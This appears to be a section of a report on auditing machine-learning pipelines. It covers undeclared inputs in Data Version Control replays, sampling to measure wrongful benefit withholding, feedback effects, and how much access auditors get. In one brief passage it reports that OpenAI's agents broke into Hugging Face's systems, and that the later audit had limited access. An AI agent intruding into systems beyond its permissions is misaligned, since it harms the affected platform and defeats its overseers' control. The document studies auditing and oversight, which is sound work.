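To find out how common undeclared inputs are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step only if one of its declared inputs has changed. Skipping the other steps avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of changes, the tool reused at least one result even though code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines.

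In a manual check of 40 such cases, 36 had a real missing dependency, but only 14 of the changes would plausibly have altered the result. That suggests a meaningful error in about 1.2% of all changes. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence an auditor would rely on, had the highest rate of out-of-date reused results, at 4.9%.

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes its model for valuing homes, had this problem. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. The pipeline did not list the script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old fairness results. The office added its scripts to the list that August, and the replay of the next 141 changes produced no more outdated results. The study does not show that anyone relied on an outdated result before then.

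An easy remedy is to automatically detect the code that each step imports and add it to the step's list of inputs. This cut the share of changes with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random 10% of reused steps and adding each missing input it exposed reduced the problem by at most 22%. Random reruns are therefore better for detecting that a list is incomplete than for completing it.

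The exact rates may not apply to companies or public agencies, because the collection includes many student and personal projects and most of the changes were not releases. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 affected steps, but only three gave a usable comparison, and the output had changed in one of them.

Suppose the tax authority now changes how it records overtime. The agency can keep its replay result, which depends on the model, the serving software and the logged requests, because none of these has changed. It has to repeat the recomputation and the copied-fault test for earnings, because those results were based on the old records. If the agency had listed only the model file as an input to these tests, it would have wrongly kept all the results.

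### Labelling live decisions

The last test compares live decisions with the truth, which the agency's own records can't provide. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that corrective action can change labels. If an honest person misses the 14-day deadline because they are in hospital, the agency records them as a fraud. Independent investigators, who don't see the model's score, should therefore decide each sampled case.

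A random sample of 1,500 claims is enough to estimate the overall rate of wrongly withheld payments, but not the rate for a small group. If 4% of claimants have just lost a job, the sample contains about 60 of them, and about 59 are honest. If the system wrongly withheld payments from five of those 59, the true rate for the group could be from 4% to 18%. The auditor therefore adds 440 claims from this group.

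| | Honest claims in the sample | Wrongly withheld | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just lost a job | 490 | 41 (8.4%) | 6% to 11% |
| Everyone else | 1,411 | 23 (1.6%) | 1.1% to 2.4% |

Simply adding the rows would give an overall rate of 3.4%, which is too high because the sample has far too many people who have just lost a job. Weighting each group by its share of all claims gives

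0.04 × 8.4% + 0.96 × 1.6% = 1.9%

The agency passes overall, with a rate slightly lower than in validation, but clearly fails for people who have just lost a job.

The same sample is much less informative about missed fraud, because the 1,500 random claims contain only about 30 frauds. If the system caught 18 of them, the true share of fraud it catches could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, which includes both the validated 70% and the 60% estimated from the copied faults. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many claims. The copied-fault test therefore estimates missed fraud more precisely, although it depends on the auditor having found the important faults.

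### Feedback that a replay can't find

A replay keeps past claims and outcomes fixed, so no number of replays can show how the system's decisions change later behaviour or later data.

A shadow run helps a little because nobody acts on its predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness on 1 September 2022, while the existing system still decided who got help. By August 2023, 22 of them had used homelessness services, about the share the researchers had expected. Only 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance, so the assistance could have prevented few of the predicted outcomes. The team planned a randomised trial to measure whether the assistance works.

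Like the bank with its declined payments, the agency could pay a small random share of the claims it would otherwise withhold, and have investigators check them afterwards. One in 20 is about eight claims a day, or 840 in 100 working days. Suppose 42% of these are fraudulent, while the agency's records label 60% of the withheld claims as fraud. The 18-point gap is too large to be chance, and probably comes mostly from honest people who didn't send documents in time. The trial would also pay about 350 fraudulent claims before investigators caught them.

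### What access auditors get

Most of these tests need logs, which outside auditors often don't get. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) describe two pilot audits, neither of which included a replay or a fault test.

The first pilot covered a system that recommends settings for a safety-critical vehicle or machine component to engineers. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead user interface designer, and inspected documents and responsibilities. Some of the data and models from development were no longer accessible. The system also did not log which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could check whether they relied on it too much. The auditors left out the data pipeline because it belonged to older infrastructure that had already received a lot of scrutiny. An old pipeline can still send wrong values to a new model,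 though leaving it out may have been reasonable for this system.

The second pilot covered the vision system of GARMI, a robot that helps older people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. The robot is meant to stop if a person's face shows pain. The project was at too early a stage to have produced enough data and model records to audit. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before they plan the audit.

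Access can be limited at large AI companies as well. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

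Running more queries can help an auditor more than seeing inside the model. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and tested how well an auditor could estimate the difference in average predictions between two groups. More queries generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internal values reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This is a reason for the agency to ask for more claims before asking for the model's weights.

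It is harder to check whether the audited organisation is honest. In another experiment, a developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, but access to the model's internal values helped considerably. The study did not test access to logs or source records, which matter more for most pipeline faults.

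Privacy and trade secrets are legitimate reasons not to hand over a full log, but the auditor doesn't always need a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The agency's staff could run the replay on their own computers while the auditor watches. The agency should give the auditor a hash of the complete log before the auditor chooses the 3,000 requests, so that awkward cases are harder to remove.

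If the agency has no usable log, the auditor can still restate the claim, interview the owners of the inputs and examine past changes. With the agency's permission, the auditor could also submit claims for invented people through the public website. These claims would test the route from the form to the decision, but they would not reveal the fault in the nightly copy, because the tax authority has no earnings records for invented people. The audit report should list the recomputation and the replay as tests that nobody could run, and recommend that the agency start logging the data required for both.
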